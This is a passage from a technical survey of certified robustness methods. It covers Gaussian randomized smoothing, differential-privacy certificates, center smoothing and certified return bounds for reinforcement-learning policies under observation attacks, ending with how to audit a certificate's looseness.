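The margin test needs a useful Lipschitz constant, which large networks rarely have. *Gaussian randomized smoothing* avoids this problem by replacing the model with a smoothed one, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs an ordinary *base classifier* on the result, and reports the label that comes up most often. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used such noise to produce the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius around an input within which the smoothed model's label can be guaranteed not to change, given only the label probabilities.

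A coupling already gives a certificate. For inputs x and x′ at distance ε, the noisy inputs follow two Gaussians with the same σ and centres ε apart. Sharing the noise would keep the noisy inputs exactly ε apart in every run, which helps only if the base classifier is itself stable. The maximal coupling instead makes the noisy inputs identical as often as possible. When they are identical, the base classifier returns the same label for both, whatever its architecture. (If the base classifier is random, the two runs share its random draws as well.) The labels therefore differ no more often than the noisy inputs do, and

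TV between the label distributions ≤ 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1.

Let p be the probability of the top label. The others have at most 1 − p between them, so the lead is at least 2p − 1. Requiring it to exceed twice the TV bound gives the certified radius

2σ · Φ⁻¹((2p + 1)/4).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.52. As p approaches 1, it approaches 0.67 and goes no further.

### The Neyman-Pearson radius

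Cohen and colleagues use p earlier. Noise around x lands with probability p in the region of inputs that the base classifier labels A. They ask how low this probability could be for noise around x′ if all we know about the region is p.

The ratio between the two Gaussian densities depends only on the position along the line from x to x′. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, the worst region collects the points where the density around x′ is lowest relative to the density around x. That region is a half-space, bounded by a plane perpendicular to the line. For noise around x to land in it with probability p, the plane must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of x′. Noise around x′ then lands in it with probability

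Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ),

which is above ½ as long as ε < σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.64. If the runner-up's probability is known to be at most p_B, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be larger.

| Probability of the top label | TV radius, σ = 0.5 | Neyman-Pearson radius, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
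| 0.999 | 0.67 | 1.55 |
| Limit as it approaches 1 | 0.67 | No limit |

The two radii differ because the event that attains the TV doesn't have the observed probability p under noise around x. At ε = 0.64, the TV between the Gaussians is 0.48, attained by the half-space on x's side of the plane midway between x and x′. Noise around x lands there 74% of the time, and noise around x′ 26% of the time. If the base classifier returned A on exactly that half-space, p would be 0.74, but the observed p is 0.9. The TV test still subtracts the full 0.48 from 0.9 and gets 0.42, which is too low to certify. A region with probability 0.9 can lose at most 0.40, which leaves it at 0.50.

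The loss comes from summarising the two Gaussians by their largest disagreement over all events before taking p into account. A better coupling wouldn't help, since the maximal coupling already attains the TV. The loss grows with p. At ε = 1 the TV is 0.68, so the TV test fails even if the base classifier returns A on every draw. With p = 0.999, the Neyman-Pearson bound still guarantees that A's probability at x′ is at least 0.86.

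Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't certify a larger radius. For any perturbation longer than this radius, some base classifier has the same p at x but a different top label at x′. If the base classifier is linear with two classes, the half-space is its real decision region, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

### The same radius as a margin test

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the radius from a Lipschitz property. It replaces each label's probability p_c(x) with the score Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)). Each score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so a perturbation of size ε reduces the lead of one score over another by at most 2ε/σ. Setting this bound equal to the top label's lead over the runner-up and solving for ε gives Cohen and colleagues' formula. The factor is 2, rather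 than the √2 in the margin test, because the Lipschitz constant applies to each score separately and not to the whole vector.

This form also shows where the TV bound is loose. The probability p can change at a rate of up to 0.40/σ when it is near ½, but only 0.18/σ at 0.9 and 0.03/σ at 0.99. For small perturbations, the TV bound uses a rate close to 0.40/σ at every p, whereas Φ⁻¹ accounts for the difference by stretching the scale where p changes slowly.

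The proofs hold however the base classifier was trained, but it must recognise noisy images for the radius to be useful. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy on unperturbed images from 67% to 44%.

Salman and colleagues added attacks on the smoothed model to its training. Each attack searches for a perturbation that lowers the correct label's average probability over many noise draws, and the network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image. This raised the share of ImageNet images classified correctly with a certified radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. The certificate was the same in both cases, so the gain came from a better base classifier.

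### Certificates from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues reached their certificate through *differential privacy*, a theory that limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one record in a database. They treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A stochastic model M is private with parameters β and γ if, for all inputs x and x′ at most ε apart and every set S of outputs,

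P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β · P(M(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

(The usual symbols are ε and δ, but ε here is the size of the perturbation.) Applying the inequality in both directions shows that the top label keeps a probability of at least (p_A − γ)/e^β, while a rival's rises to at most e^β p_B + γ. The top label is safe if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

When β = 0, the privacy condition becomes TV ≤ γ, and the test reduces to the usual requirement that the top class lead by more than 2γ.

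A positive β can do better because it limits the rival's growth in proportion to its starting probability. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.64, Gaussian noise satisfies the inequality with β = 0.82 and γ = 0.27. A rival that starts at 0.1 then reaches at most e^0.82 × 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.50, which is the Neyman-Pearson limit. The privacy inequality can therefore match that limit if one chooses β to suit p and uses the exact γ. Lecuyer and colleagues used a simpler standard formula for Gaussian noise, which gives a larger γ and requires β ≤ 1. With σ = 0.5, that formula gives a radius of only 0.20 at p = 0.9 and at most 0.29 at any p.

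The privacy argument also allows the noise to be added inside the network. If the noise goes in after the first layer, the proof needs a Lipschitz constant only for that layer. The later layers receive only noisy values, so they can't weaken the guarantee, as long as no skip connection carries clean values past the noise. For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues put the noise in a small separate network trained to reproduce its input, then placed that network in front of an existing classifier.

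Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, applied the method to transformers that process an image as a sequence of patches. Since attention has no global Lipschitz constant, they added the noise right after the patch embedding, the linear layer that turns each patch into a vector. Gaussian noise worked, but Laplace noise, which Lecuyer and colleagues had also used, failed. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 93% without noise to 29% at the lowest noise level.

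Accuracy fell because the method limits the layer before the Laplace noise by dividing its weights by a bound on how much the layer can stretch a change, measured in the sum norm. For the patch embedding, this bound was about 120 times the spectral norm, so the division left the signal at about 4% of the noise. Dividing by the spectral norm instead brought accuracy back to 85.5%.

That repair broke the certificate, because the standard guarantee for Laplace noise needs a limit on the shift in the sum norm and the spectral norm limits only its Euclidean length. Converting one to the other costs a factor of √d, about 111 for this layer. Yan and colleagues adapted an earlier result that avoids the conversion. If the Euclidean shift is at most S and the Laplace noise has scale b, the model is private for any γ with

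β = S²/(2b²) + (S/b)√(2 ln(1/γ)).

The logarithm of the ratio between the two noise densities is a sum of independent terms, one for each coordinate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far this sum deviates from its mean. The bound depends on the sum of the squared shifts, which is at most S² in any dimension.

With the repaired certificate, the transformer classified 51.65% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certified radius of 0.05. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing of the input reached 75.75% with the same architecture and training budget, although the two models were almost equally accurate without certification (about 81%). Adding noise at the input is therefore the better choice for Euclidean perturbations. Yan and colleagues don't dispute this and present their result as an explanation of what goes wrong when noise is added deeper in the network.

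Robustness can also imply privacy. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an observer who sees only the label and tries to tell whether the input was x or another input within the certified radius. The observer can't distinguish the two inputs if both produce the same label, so a smoothing certificate with failure probability α limits the observer's advantage over guessing to α/2.

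### Center smoothing for outputs other than labels

A face detector returns a box, and an image-reconstruction model returns a picture. Requiring such outputs to stay exactly the same when the input changes slightly is too strict, so a bound on how far they move is more useful. In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) run the base model on many noisy copies of the input and return the centre of the smallest ball, under the output metric, that contains at least half of the outputs. Unlike an average, this centre isn't sensitive to a few extreme outputs.

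Let c be the centre for input x, and suppose that a ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the outputs for every x′ within ε of x. The certificate is then

d_out(c, c′) ≤ 2R,

where c′ is the centre for x′. To see why, compare two balls at x′. The ball around c contains more than half of the outputs there, and the smallest ball around c′ contains at least half, so they have an output y in common. The smallest ball has radius at most R, because the ball around c would otherwise be a smaller choice. Each centre is thus within R of y, and the triangle inequality gives 2R.

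R follows from the Neyman-Pearson bound. A ball keeps more than half of the outputs under every allowed perturbation if it contains more than a share Φ(ε/σ) of them at x, which is 84% for ε = σ and 98% for ε = 2σ. One can therefore compute R from the distances between c and the sampled outputs. If the outputs are labels, with distinct labels at distance 1, the centre is the majority label. R is then zero exactly when that label's share p exceeds Φ(ε/σ), which is Cohen and colleagues' condition.

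Finding the smallest ball is NP-complete for a general metric, so Kumar and Goldstein center the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This ball is at most twice as large as the smallest one, and the certified bound rises from 2R to 3R. The bound is 10R for a perceptual distance between images that satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2.

On a face detector, with ε = 2σ and perturbations up to 0.5, the median certified distance stayed below 0.2. A distance below 0.2 means that the boxes for the original and perturbed images must overlap by at least 80%, measured as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. This guarantee applies to the two centres but does not bound W1, because almost half of the individual outputs at x′ could lie arbitrarily far away.

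### Sampling cost and failure probability

No one can compute p exactly for a large network, so smoothing certificates rely on estimates from random samples, which have a small chance of being unrepresentative.

| Certificate | Random draws per input | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Margin test with a proved L | None | None |
| TV test with exact label probabilities and a proved TV bound | None | None |
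| Gaussian smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 100 to choose the label, 100,000 to bound p | At most 0.1% |
| Privacy-based, Yan and colleagues | 300 | At most 5% |
| Center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein | Two batches of 10,000 for the centre, 1,000,000 to find R | At most 1% |

Cohen and colleagues choose the label with one batch of draws and bound its probability with another. Using the same batch for both would overestimate the probability of a label that won by luck. They replace p in the radius formula with a lower confidence limit, and abstain if that limit is ½ or less. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. Center smoothing took one to three minutes per input.

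The 0.1% is the chance that the draws produce a radius that is too large. It isn't the chance that an attack succeeds, since a correct certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes the decision. The 0.1% applies to each input separately, so around ten certificates could be false among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.

The number of draws also limits the radius. If all n draws return the same label, the lower confidence limit for p is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed failure probability. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.1%, the largest possible radius is 1.23 for a thousand draws and 1.91 for a hundred thousand. The Neyman-Pearson radius has no limit in theory, but each further increase takes many more draws. Center smoothing has a similar limit. The face-detector experiment used 10,000 draws to find R, just enough for ε = 2σ. At a slightly larger ε, the required share of outputs,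 including the allowance for sampling error, would exceed 100%.

Privacy-based certificates use fewer draws, so their estimates are less precise. In PixelDP, the method of Lecuyer and colleagues, γ is part of the proved inequality and adds no chance of failure, so the whole failure probability comes from estimating the average scores. With ten classes, 300 draws and a 5% failure probability, their Hoeffding bound gives every score a margin of error of ±0.10. Yan and colleagues use tighter confidence limits, but their certified share at radius 0.05 still rose from 51.65% to 56.30% when they increased the number of draws from 300 to 1,000.

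A smoothing certificate describes the vote over all possible noise, which a running system estimates from a limited number of noise samples. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can push the top label's probability so close to ½ that a small sample is inconclusive and the system abstains. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the label keeps a clear lead. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, keeping the label's probability above 0.6 reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.51.

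## Certifying a policy's actions and its return

A policy acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situations it will face later, whereas a classifier's mistake on one input doesn't affect the next input. Researchers usually model this as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the environment is in a state s, the policy chooses an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state whose distribution depends only on s and a. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for a *discount* γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the return is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

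### Attacks on what the policy observes

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2020) introduced the attack model that much later work adopts. At each step, an attacker replaces the true state s with another state from an allowed set, such as the states within distance ε of s. The policy acts on this false observation, but the reward and next state still depend on s. For example, a car with a wrong GPS reading plans its route from the wrong place, but its true position determines whether it hits a wall.

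The smallest example from Zhang and colleagues has three states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. At γ = 0.99, the best policy has a return of 100 without an attacker. An attacker who can replace the observed state with any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that picks actions at random has a return of 50 with or without the attacker, because its actions don't depend on the observed state. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, against the strongest attacker, there may be no single policy that is best in every state.

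### Stable actions, stable trajectories and stable returns

A certificate might guarantee that one action stays the same, that the whole sequence of states stays close to the unattacked one, or that the return falls by no more than a stated amount.

A policy with a few discrete actions is a classifier whose labels are actions, so a classifier certificate can guarantee that a small input change won't alter the action chosen at a given step. If the certificate holds at every step of an episode, the attacked episode is identical to the original and earns the same return. Zhang and colleagues tested this on four Atari games, with an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range. Over 50 episodes, they certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

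A single uncertified step breaks this argument, since the rest of the episode could then take any course. Even with 98.4% of steps certified, a hundred steps contain 1.6 uncertified ones on average. But the RoadRunner agent scored about as much under attack (44,732) as without it (44,638). Another of their Pong agents kept all 21 points under attack, although they could not certify any of its actions.

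The return can stay nearly the same even when many actions change. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Pong player's moves matter much less while the ball is far away. But a small change in trajectory can greatly reduce the return if the reward has a jump, as when a car ends up one centimetre inside a wall instead of one centimetre short of it.

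### How far the states can drift

The coupling arguments for loops also bound the drift of a trajectory. Run the policy twice from the same state, once with true observations and once under attack, and let D(t) be the expected distance between the two states at step t. Three constants matter:

- K, the *closed-loop constant*, is the W1 Lipschitz constant of one full step of observing, acting and moving, without an attack.
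- L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant.
- K_a limits how far the next state moves per unit of change in the action.

Suppose the two runs are in states s and s′. If both observed their true states, the expected distance after the next step would be at most K times the current distance. The attack changes the second run's action by at most L_π ε, which moves its next state by at most a further K_a L_π ε. Writing c for K_a L_π and using the triangle inequality,

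D(t+1) ≤ K·D(t) + c·ε.

Since D(0) = 0, this gives D(t) ≤ cε(1 + K + … + K^(t−1)), the same sum as for errors in a simulator. If K is below 1, the drift never exceeds cε/(1 − K). Otherwise the bound is finite for any fixed t but grows without limit as t increases.

It is important to compute K for the whole loop, because bounding the environment and the policy separately can give a much looser bound. Suppose the state is a number that follows s(t+1) = 1.2 s(t) + a(t), and the policy's action is −0.7 times its observation. One full step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so K = 0.5, c = 0.7, and the drift stays below 1.4ε. A constant observation error of ε produces a drift that approaches this limit. Bounding the environment and the policy separately means adding their constants, which gives K = 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9. The bound after 20 steps is then about 290,000ε, because the sum does not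 account for the policy's action opposing the growth of the state.

A policy that always outputs 0 has c = 0, so the attack causes no drift. But the state then grows by 20% per step, which the controller was supposed to prevent.

If the reward depends on the state and changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, adding up the discounted drift bounds the loss of return:

loss ≤ L_r · γcε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

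This requires only γK < 1, so K can be slightly above 1 when γ = 0.99. In the example, with L_r = 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.4. For many robots no such K exists, because two almost identical postures can lead to one robot standing and another on the floor, which makes K very large around those postures. The value of K also depends on the state metric, and a later section considers bisimulation metrics, which compare states by their rewards and transitions.

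### From a change in actions to a loss of return

For policies that choose actions at random, there is a return bound that needs no assumption about how smoothly the environment responds. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* derives it from the *performance-difference lemma*, which compares two policies by switching from one to the other a step at a time. Let π be the policy with true observations and π′ the same policy under attack. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π′ afterwards. Then

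return of π − return of π′ = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) Q(s, a) ],

where the average is over the states that π visits, with later visits discounted.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then Q lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ). The sum over actions is therefore at most R/(1 − γ) times the TV between the two action distributions, and

loss ≤ R/(1 − γ)² · TV,

with the TV taken at its largest over all states and allowed observations. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the attacker can act at every step, and the other because one bad action can spoil all the rewards that follow. Zhang and colleagues had proved a similar bound with a constant of about 19,800R at γ = 0.99, where this one has 10,000R. Their version also allows rewards as low as −R, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

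With rewards up to 1, the return is at most 100, so a bound that multiplies the total variation distance by 10,000 is only informative if that distance is below 0.01. This means the attacker must be unable to change more than one action in a hundred.

A coupling argument does better. Use the maximal coupling for the actions and the same random draws for the environment. As with generated text, the two runs are still identical after t steps with probability at least (1 − TV)ᵗ. Adding up the rewards that can be lost after the first disagreement gives, for R = 1,

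loss ≤ TV / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γ·TV)).

For small TV, the coupling bound is nearly the same as the lemma's bound. For larger TV, it counts lost future rewards only once, while the lemma's bound counts the same lost rewards many times.

| Largest TV at any step | Bound from the lemma | Bound from coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 92 |

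The coupling bound can't be improved without further assumptions. If one wrong action ends all future reward, and the attack causes a wrong action at each step with probability equal to the TV distance, the loss equals the bound.

### The numbers for CartPole

CartPole is a standard task in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. On this task, the behavior-cloning study set a target Lipschitz constant of 10 for its network and tested perturbations of size 0.1. With m = 2 actions, its softmax theorem multiplies the change in the logits by m²/2 = 2, so the TV bound is 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2. TV never exceeds 1, so this bound is vacuous even before multiplying by the factor of 10,000.

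The sharper softmax inequality from earlier, which bounds the TV by half the largest logit change, lowers the TV bound to 0.5. The coupling guarantees that the two runs agree for only one step on average, and the certified loss is 99 out of 100. To limit the loss to 10, the TV would have to be at most 0.0011 and the network's constant at most 0.022, which is 450 times smaller than the target. A policy that flat would push left or right with almost the same probabilities in every state, so it couldn't balance the pole.

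### Deterministic policies

For deterministic policies, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* measures the change in action with W1 instead of TV. The performance-difference lemma still applies, but now the proof needs Q to be Lipschitz in the action. The resulting bound is

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (L_r + γR·L_P/(1 − γ)) · L_π ε,

where L_r limits the change in reward per unit of action, and L_P limits the change in the next state's distribution, measured in TV. With L_r, L_P and R all equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L_π ε is again 10,000.

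The need for a finite L_P is a more serious problem than the size of the factor. In a deterministic environment, two slightly different actions usually lead to two slightly different next states. The TV distance between those next states is 1 however close they are, so no finite L_P exists. The study tests deterministic policies on three walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the state and action determine the next state, so the study's theorem doesn't cover these tests. Measuring the change in the next state with W1 as well would avoid this problem, but the proof would then need a condition like γK < 1 from the drift bound.

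The study's bound on L_π is also looser than necessary. It limits the largest change in any one coordinate of the action, then multiplies by the number of coordinates m to bound the Euclidean distance, although multiplying by √m is enough. Humanoid, the largest of the walking tasks, has 17 motors, so m = 17. With a network constant of 5 and ε = 0.03, the bound on the change in action is 2.55 using m and 0.62 using √m.

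### What the experiments found

Behavior cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions. The study recorded 100 episodes from an expert in each task and trained policies on them, with and without a penalty that applies when the product of the layer norms exceeds a target. A network trained with the penalty may still exceed the target.

The attacks included random noise and a network trained to change the policy's action as much as possible. A third attack, Zhang and colleagues' Robust Sarsa, estimates the return of each action and searches for an observation that leads the policy to choose one with a low estimated return. The "worst attack" columns give the lowest average return among the attacks, with the standard deviation over 300 episodes.

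| Task | ε | No attack, ordinary | No attack, penalised | Worst attack, ordinary | Worst attack, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.03 | 3,340 ± 81 | 3,330 ± 122 | 889 ± 496 | 1,094 ± 510 |
| Walker2D | 0.03 | 4,378 ± 11 | 4,370 ± 148 | 1,394 ± 1,551 | 2,268 ± 1,689 |
| Humanoid | 0.03 | 5,399 ± 637 | 5,313 ± 1,409 | 2,348 ± 1,317 | 3,548 ± 1,023 |
| CartPole | 0.10 | 483 ± 35 | 473 ± 43 | 186 ± 7 | 207 ± 14 |

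The penalty raised the worst average return in every task and lowered the return only slightly when there was no attack. A rival method, which trains the policy against observations chosen to change its action, did no better than ordinary training in Hopper, Walker2D and CartPole and only slightly better in Humanoid. The gain from the penalty depends a lot on the attack. In CartPole, it raised the return from 195 to 301 against the trained attack network, but only from 186 to 207 against Robust Sarsa.

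In Hopper and Walker2D, the spread between episodes is much larger than the gain. Averaging over 300 episodes makes it less likely that the gain is luck, but the episodes come from only four trained copies of each attacker, so they are not 300 independent tests. A stronger attack could also lower every figure in the last two columns.

The gain probably came from the penalty making the policies less sensitive in the states they actually visit. The certificate doesn't explain it, because the study reports no numerical certificate and the guaranteed return in the CartPole calculation is only about 1 out of 100. The penalised policy still balanced the pole for 207 steps on average under the worst attack. The study also found that smaller targets generally gave more robust policies, until the network could no longer copy the expert well.

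### Pruning lowers the bound, but not always the sensitivity

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, try to shrink the constant by deleting weights from the policy network. They combine Zhang and colleagues' return bound with a product of layer norms. For each layer, they use the smaller of two quantities: the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum, where both sums are of the weights' absolute values. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either quantity, so pruning cannot raise the bound.

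Pruning can still raise the network's true sensitivity. For example, a single linear layer with weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm, and therefore a true Lipschitz constant, of 1.41. Deleting the −1 raises the true constant to 1.62, because that weight had been cancelling part of another's effect. The bound of Pedley and colleagues nevertheless falls from 2 to 1.73. So the theorem shows only that pruning can't worsen this particular bound, which is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

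For softmax policies, their conversion from logits to TV also uses too small a constant. They multiply the Euclidean length of the logit change by ¼, but the range bound gives √2/4. With two equally likely actions, the ratio of TV to that length can approach √2/4 as the change shrinks, so a certificate that uses their formula needs an extra factor of √2.

In tests on three walking tasks, moderate pruning raised the return under attack to between 1.1 and 1.6 times that of the unpruned network. Removing around 30–50% of the weights worked best for Hopper and Walker2d, and 50–70% for HalfCheetah. These are measured returns against known attacks. Training also continued between pruning steps, which can increase the weights again. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. It includes a factor of about 19,800, so modest reductions in the layer norms are far from enough to make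 it useful.

### Treating the whole episode as one noisy decision

Kumar and colleagues certify a policy's return without analysing the environment or its rewards. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, play many episodes, and treat each episode as a single random trial that either reaches a given score or doesn't. Zhang and colleagues thought a certified return was impossible for most tasks, because the environment and its rewards are too complicated to analyse.

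Their attacker has a total budget B for the episode. The squared Euclidean lengths of all the perturbations must add up to at most B², and the attacker may divide this freely between steps. If the policy reaches a score with probability p when there is no attack, it still reaches that score under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same formula as for a smoothed classifier, but the classifier proof doesn't carry over directly. The attacker may learn something about the noise in the first observation from the policy's first action, and can use that to choose the second perturbation. The noisy observations then no longer follow a Gaussian with a fixed shift.

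Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting in this way can't lower the probability below the bound. Their proof starts with the last two perturbations and holds everything before them fixed. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the combined length of these two perturbations matters. The attacker does at least as well by putting all of that length into the earlier one. Repeating this step moves the whole budget to the first observation, where the attacker has nothing to adapt to and the ordinary Neyman-Pearson argument applies.

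The formula also gives the best possible bound. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the policy succeeds only if one noisy coordinate falls below a threshold. In this game, the success probability under attack equals the bound.

To bound the expected return, they apply the formula at every possible score and add up the results. They estimate the probabilities from 10,000 episodes, with an allowance for sampling error. Suppose the lowest possible score is 0 and the policy got the full score in all 10,000 episodes. At their 95% confidence level, the allowance lowers p to 0.986. The table gives the share of the full score that each method can then guarantee.

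| Budget B | Neyman-Pearson bound | TV bound | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| σ | 89% | 60% | 59% |
| 2σ | 58% | 30% | 19% |
| 3σ | 21% | 12% | 0% |

The tests used CartPole, Mountain Car (driving an underpowered car up a hill), a single round of Pong, and 250 steps of Freeway. In Pong and CartPole, the smoothed policy's certified average return was higher than the return an undefended policy achieved under attack. The smoothed policies also did much better against attacks than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the certificates are loose or the attacks were weak.

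Comparing this certificate with the earlier ones requires care because B limits the attack over the whole episode, while ε limits it at each step. An attacker who moves each of 500 observations by 0.1 uses a total budget of 0.1 × √500 = 2.2. With σ = 0.2, that is 11σ, and the formula guarantees practically nothing for a budget that large. Kumar and colleagues also found that their certificates don't scale to a full game of Pong. The method treats the game as one trial, so it can't use the fact that each round starts afresh and the attacker must divide the budget between rounds.

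### Other certificates from the same noise

*CROP* (2021) offers several bounds based on smoothing. One shows that the expected return is a Lipschitz function of the perturbation, but a Lipschitz bound is quite loose even with the best possible constant, as the last column of the table indicates. Another applies to a percentile of the return, which a few extreme episodes can't distort. Similarly, the formula of Kumar and colleagues implies that for B = σ, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return without attack.

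A third approach in *CROP* smooths each state separately and searches for an absolute lower bound on the return. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes it as a systematic search through the action changes that an attacker could cause. This search can become very large. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million sequences to check.

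*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) starts from a divergence between the distributions of whole episodes with and without an attack. It computes the lowest expected return over all distributions within a given divergence of the unattacked one. Duality reduces this problem to a convex optimisation over two numbers. The method uses 1,000 episodes to choose the two numbers and 10,000 more to compute the bound with 99% confidence. For CartPole, each budget takes 0.016 seconds, compared with 0.039 for the method of Kumar and colleagues. These times can't include playing the episodes, which probably takes most of the total time.

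Mu and colleagues report tighter bounds than Kumar and colleagues as the budget grows, especially in Freeway. Any valid gain must come from how the two methods handle a finite sample, not from the divergence. In the one-step game, the return can depend on the noisy coordinate in a way that makes the Neyman-Pearson bound hold with equality at every score at once, so no valid method that knows only the exact distribution of unattacked returns can beat that bound.

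The lowest return in the sample isn't a safe substitute for the lowest possible return. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes without an attack may not appear in the sample, but an attack with B = 2σ could make it happen in 4% of episodes.

Mu and colleagues also use the TV bound to certify perturbations with a limited sum of absolute changes. The Neyman-Pearson bound already covers this case and is stronger. A perturbation's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of its absolute changes, and the two are equal for the worst perturbation, which alters a single coordinate. A more useful extension covers attackers who change a limited number of the policy's actions instead of its observations. The defence against them is to make the policy sometimes choose a bad action at random, during training as well as in use.

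Li and colleagues extend the method to users who care more about bad outcomes than about the average return. They replace the expected return with (1/β) log E[exp(β · return)] for a negative β, which penalises variation. For β = −0.2, a certain return of 10 is worth 10, while an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth 3.4.

Li and colleagues assume in their derivation that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. They attribute this assumption to the earlier work, but Kumar and colleagues prove there that such an attack is the worst case. Their theorem applies to any event in an episode, so it limits the divergences that Li and colleagues use and makes the assumption unnecessary for Euclidean budgets. The theorem also gives a risk-sensitive bound directly, because a lower limit on the chance of reaching each score implies a lower limit on any measure that rises with the score.

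Li and colleagues then ask whether training can raise the certified bound, a goal *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) had pursued by maximising the certified radius. They trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion on CartPole, on landing a spacecraft, and on deciding when to repair a machine that wears out. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, even for the ordinary expected return, but too much lowered it.

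The largest improvements came at large budgets, where the evidence is hardest to interpret. The spacecraft task used σ = 0.05 and budgets up to 1, or 20σ. Beyond about 4σ, a certificate computed from 10,000 episodes can guarantee little more than the lowest possible return, so the differences between policies at those budgets probably reflect how bad each policy's worst sampled episodes were.

The machine task suggests how risk aversion could help at smaller budgets. The best policy repairs the machine once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. A badly worn machine is then further above the threshold, so a moderate error in the observed wear no longer prevents the repair. If the threshold is too low, the policy makes unnecessary repairs, which lower the certified return.

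## Measuring how loose a certificate is and whether it covers the deployed system

A correct certificate can still be useless if its bound is thousands of times larger than any shift that occurs, or if its proof applies to a slightly different system from the one in use. An audit should check for both problems, first measuring how far the outputs actually shift.

### Bracketing the true shift

Let S be the largest W1 shift that any allowed perturbation of x can cause. The certificate bounds S from above. For a lower bound, take one allowed perturbation x′ and one 1-Lipschitz test function f. With Y drawn from M(x) and Y′ from M(x′),

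|E f(Y) − E f(Y′)| ≤ S ≤ Lε.

An attack supplies x′ by searching for a perturbation that changes the output a lot. If the left side is 2 and the certified bound is 5, the bound is at most 2.5 times too large. If the left side exceeds the bound by more than sampling error can explain, the certificate is false, so this measurement can also expose a mistake in the proof or the code.

When the output is a single number, f(y) = y is often good enough. For images, f can be a neural network trained to make the difference on the left as large as possible. Brau and colleagues note that Wasserstein GANs, a type of image generator, already use such a network to compare generated images with real ones. The lower bound is valid only if the network has a proved Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The constructions with orthogonal layers provide this.

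A weak attack makes a certificate look looser than it is. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one classifier kept 44.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. An attack adapted to an unusual component of that classifier lowered its accuracy to 42.25%, which moved it from first place to second.

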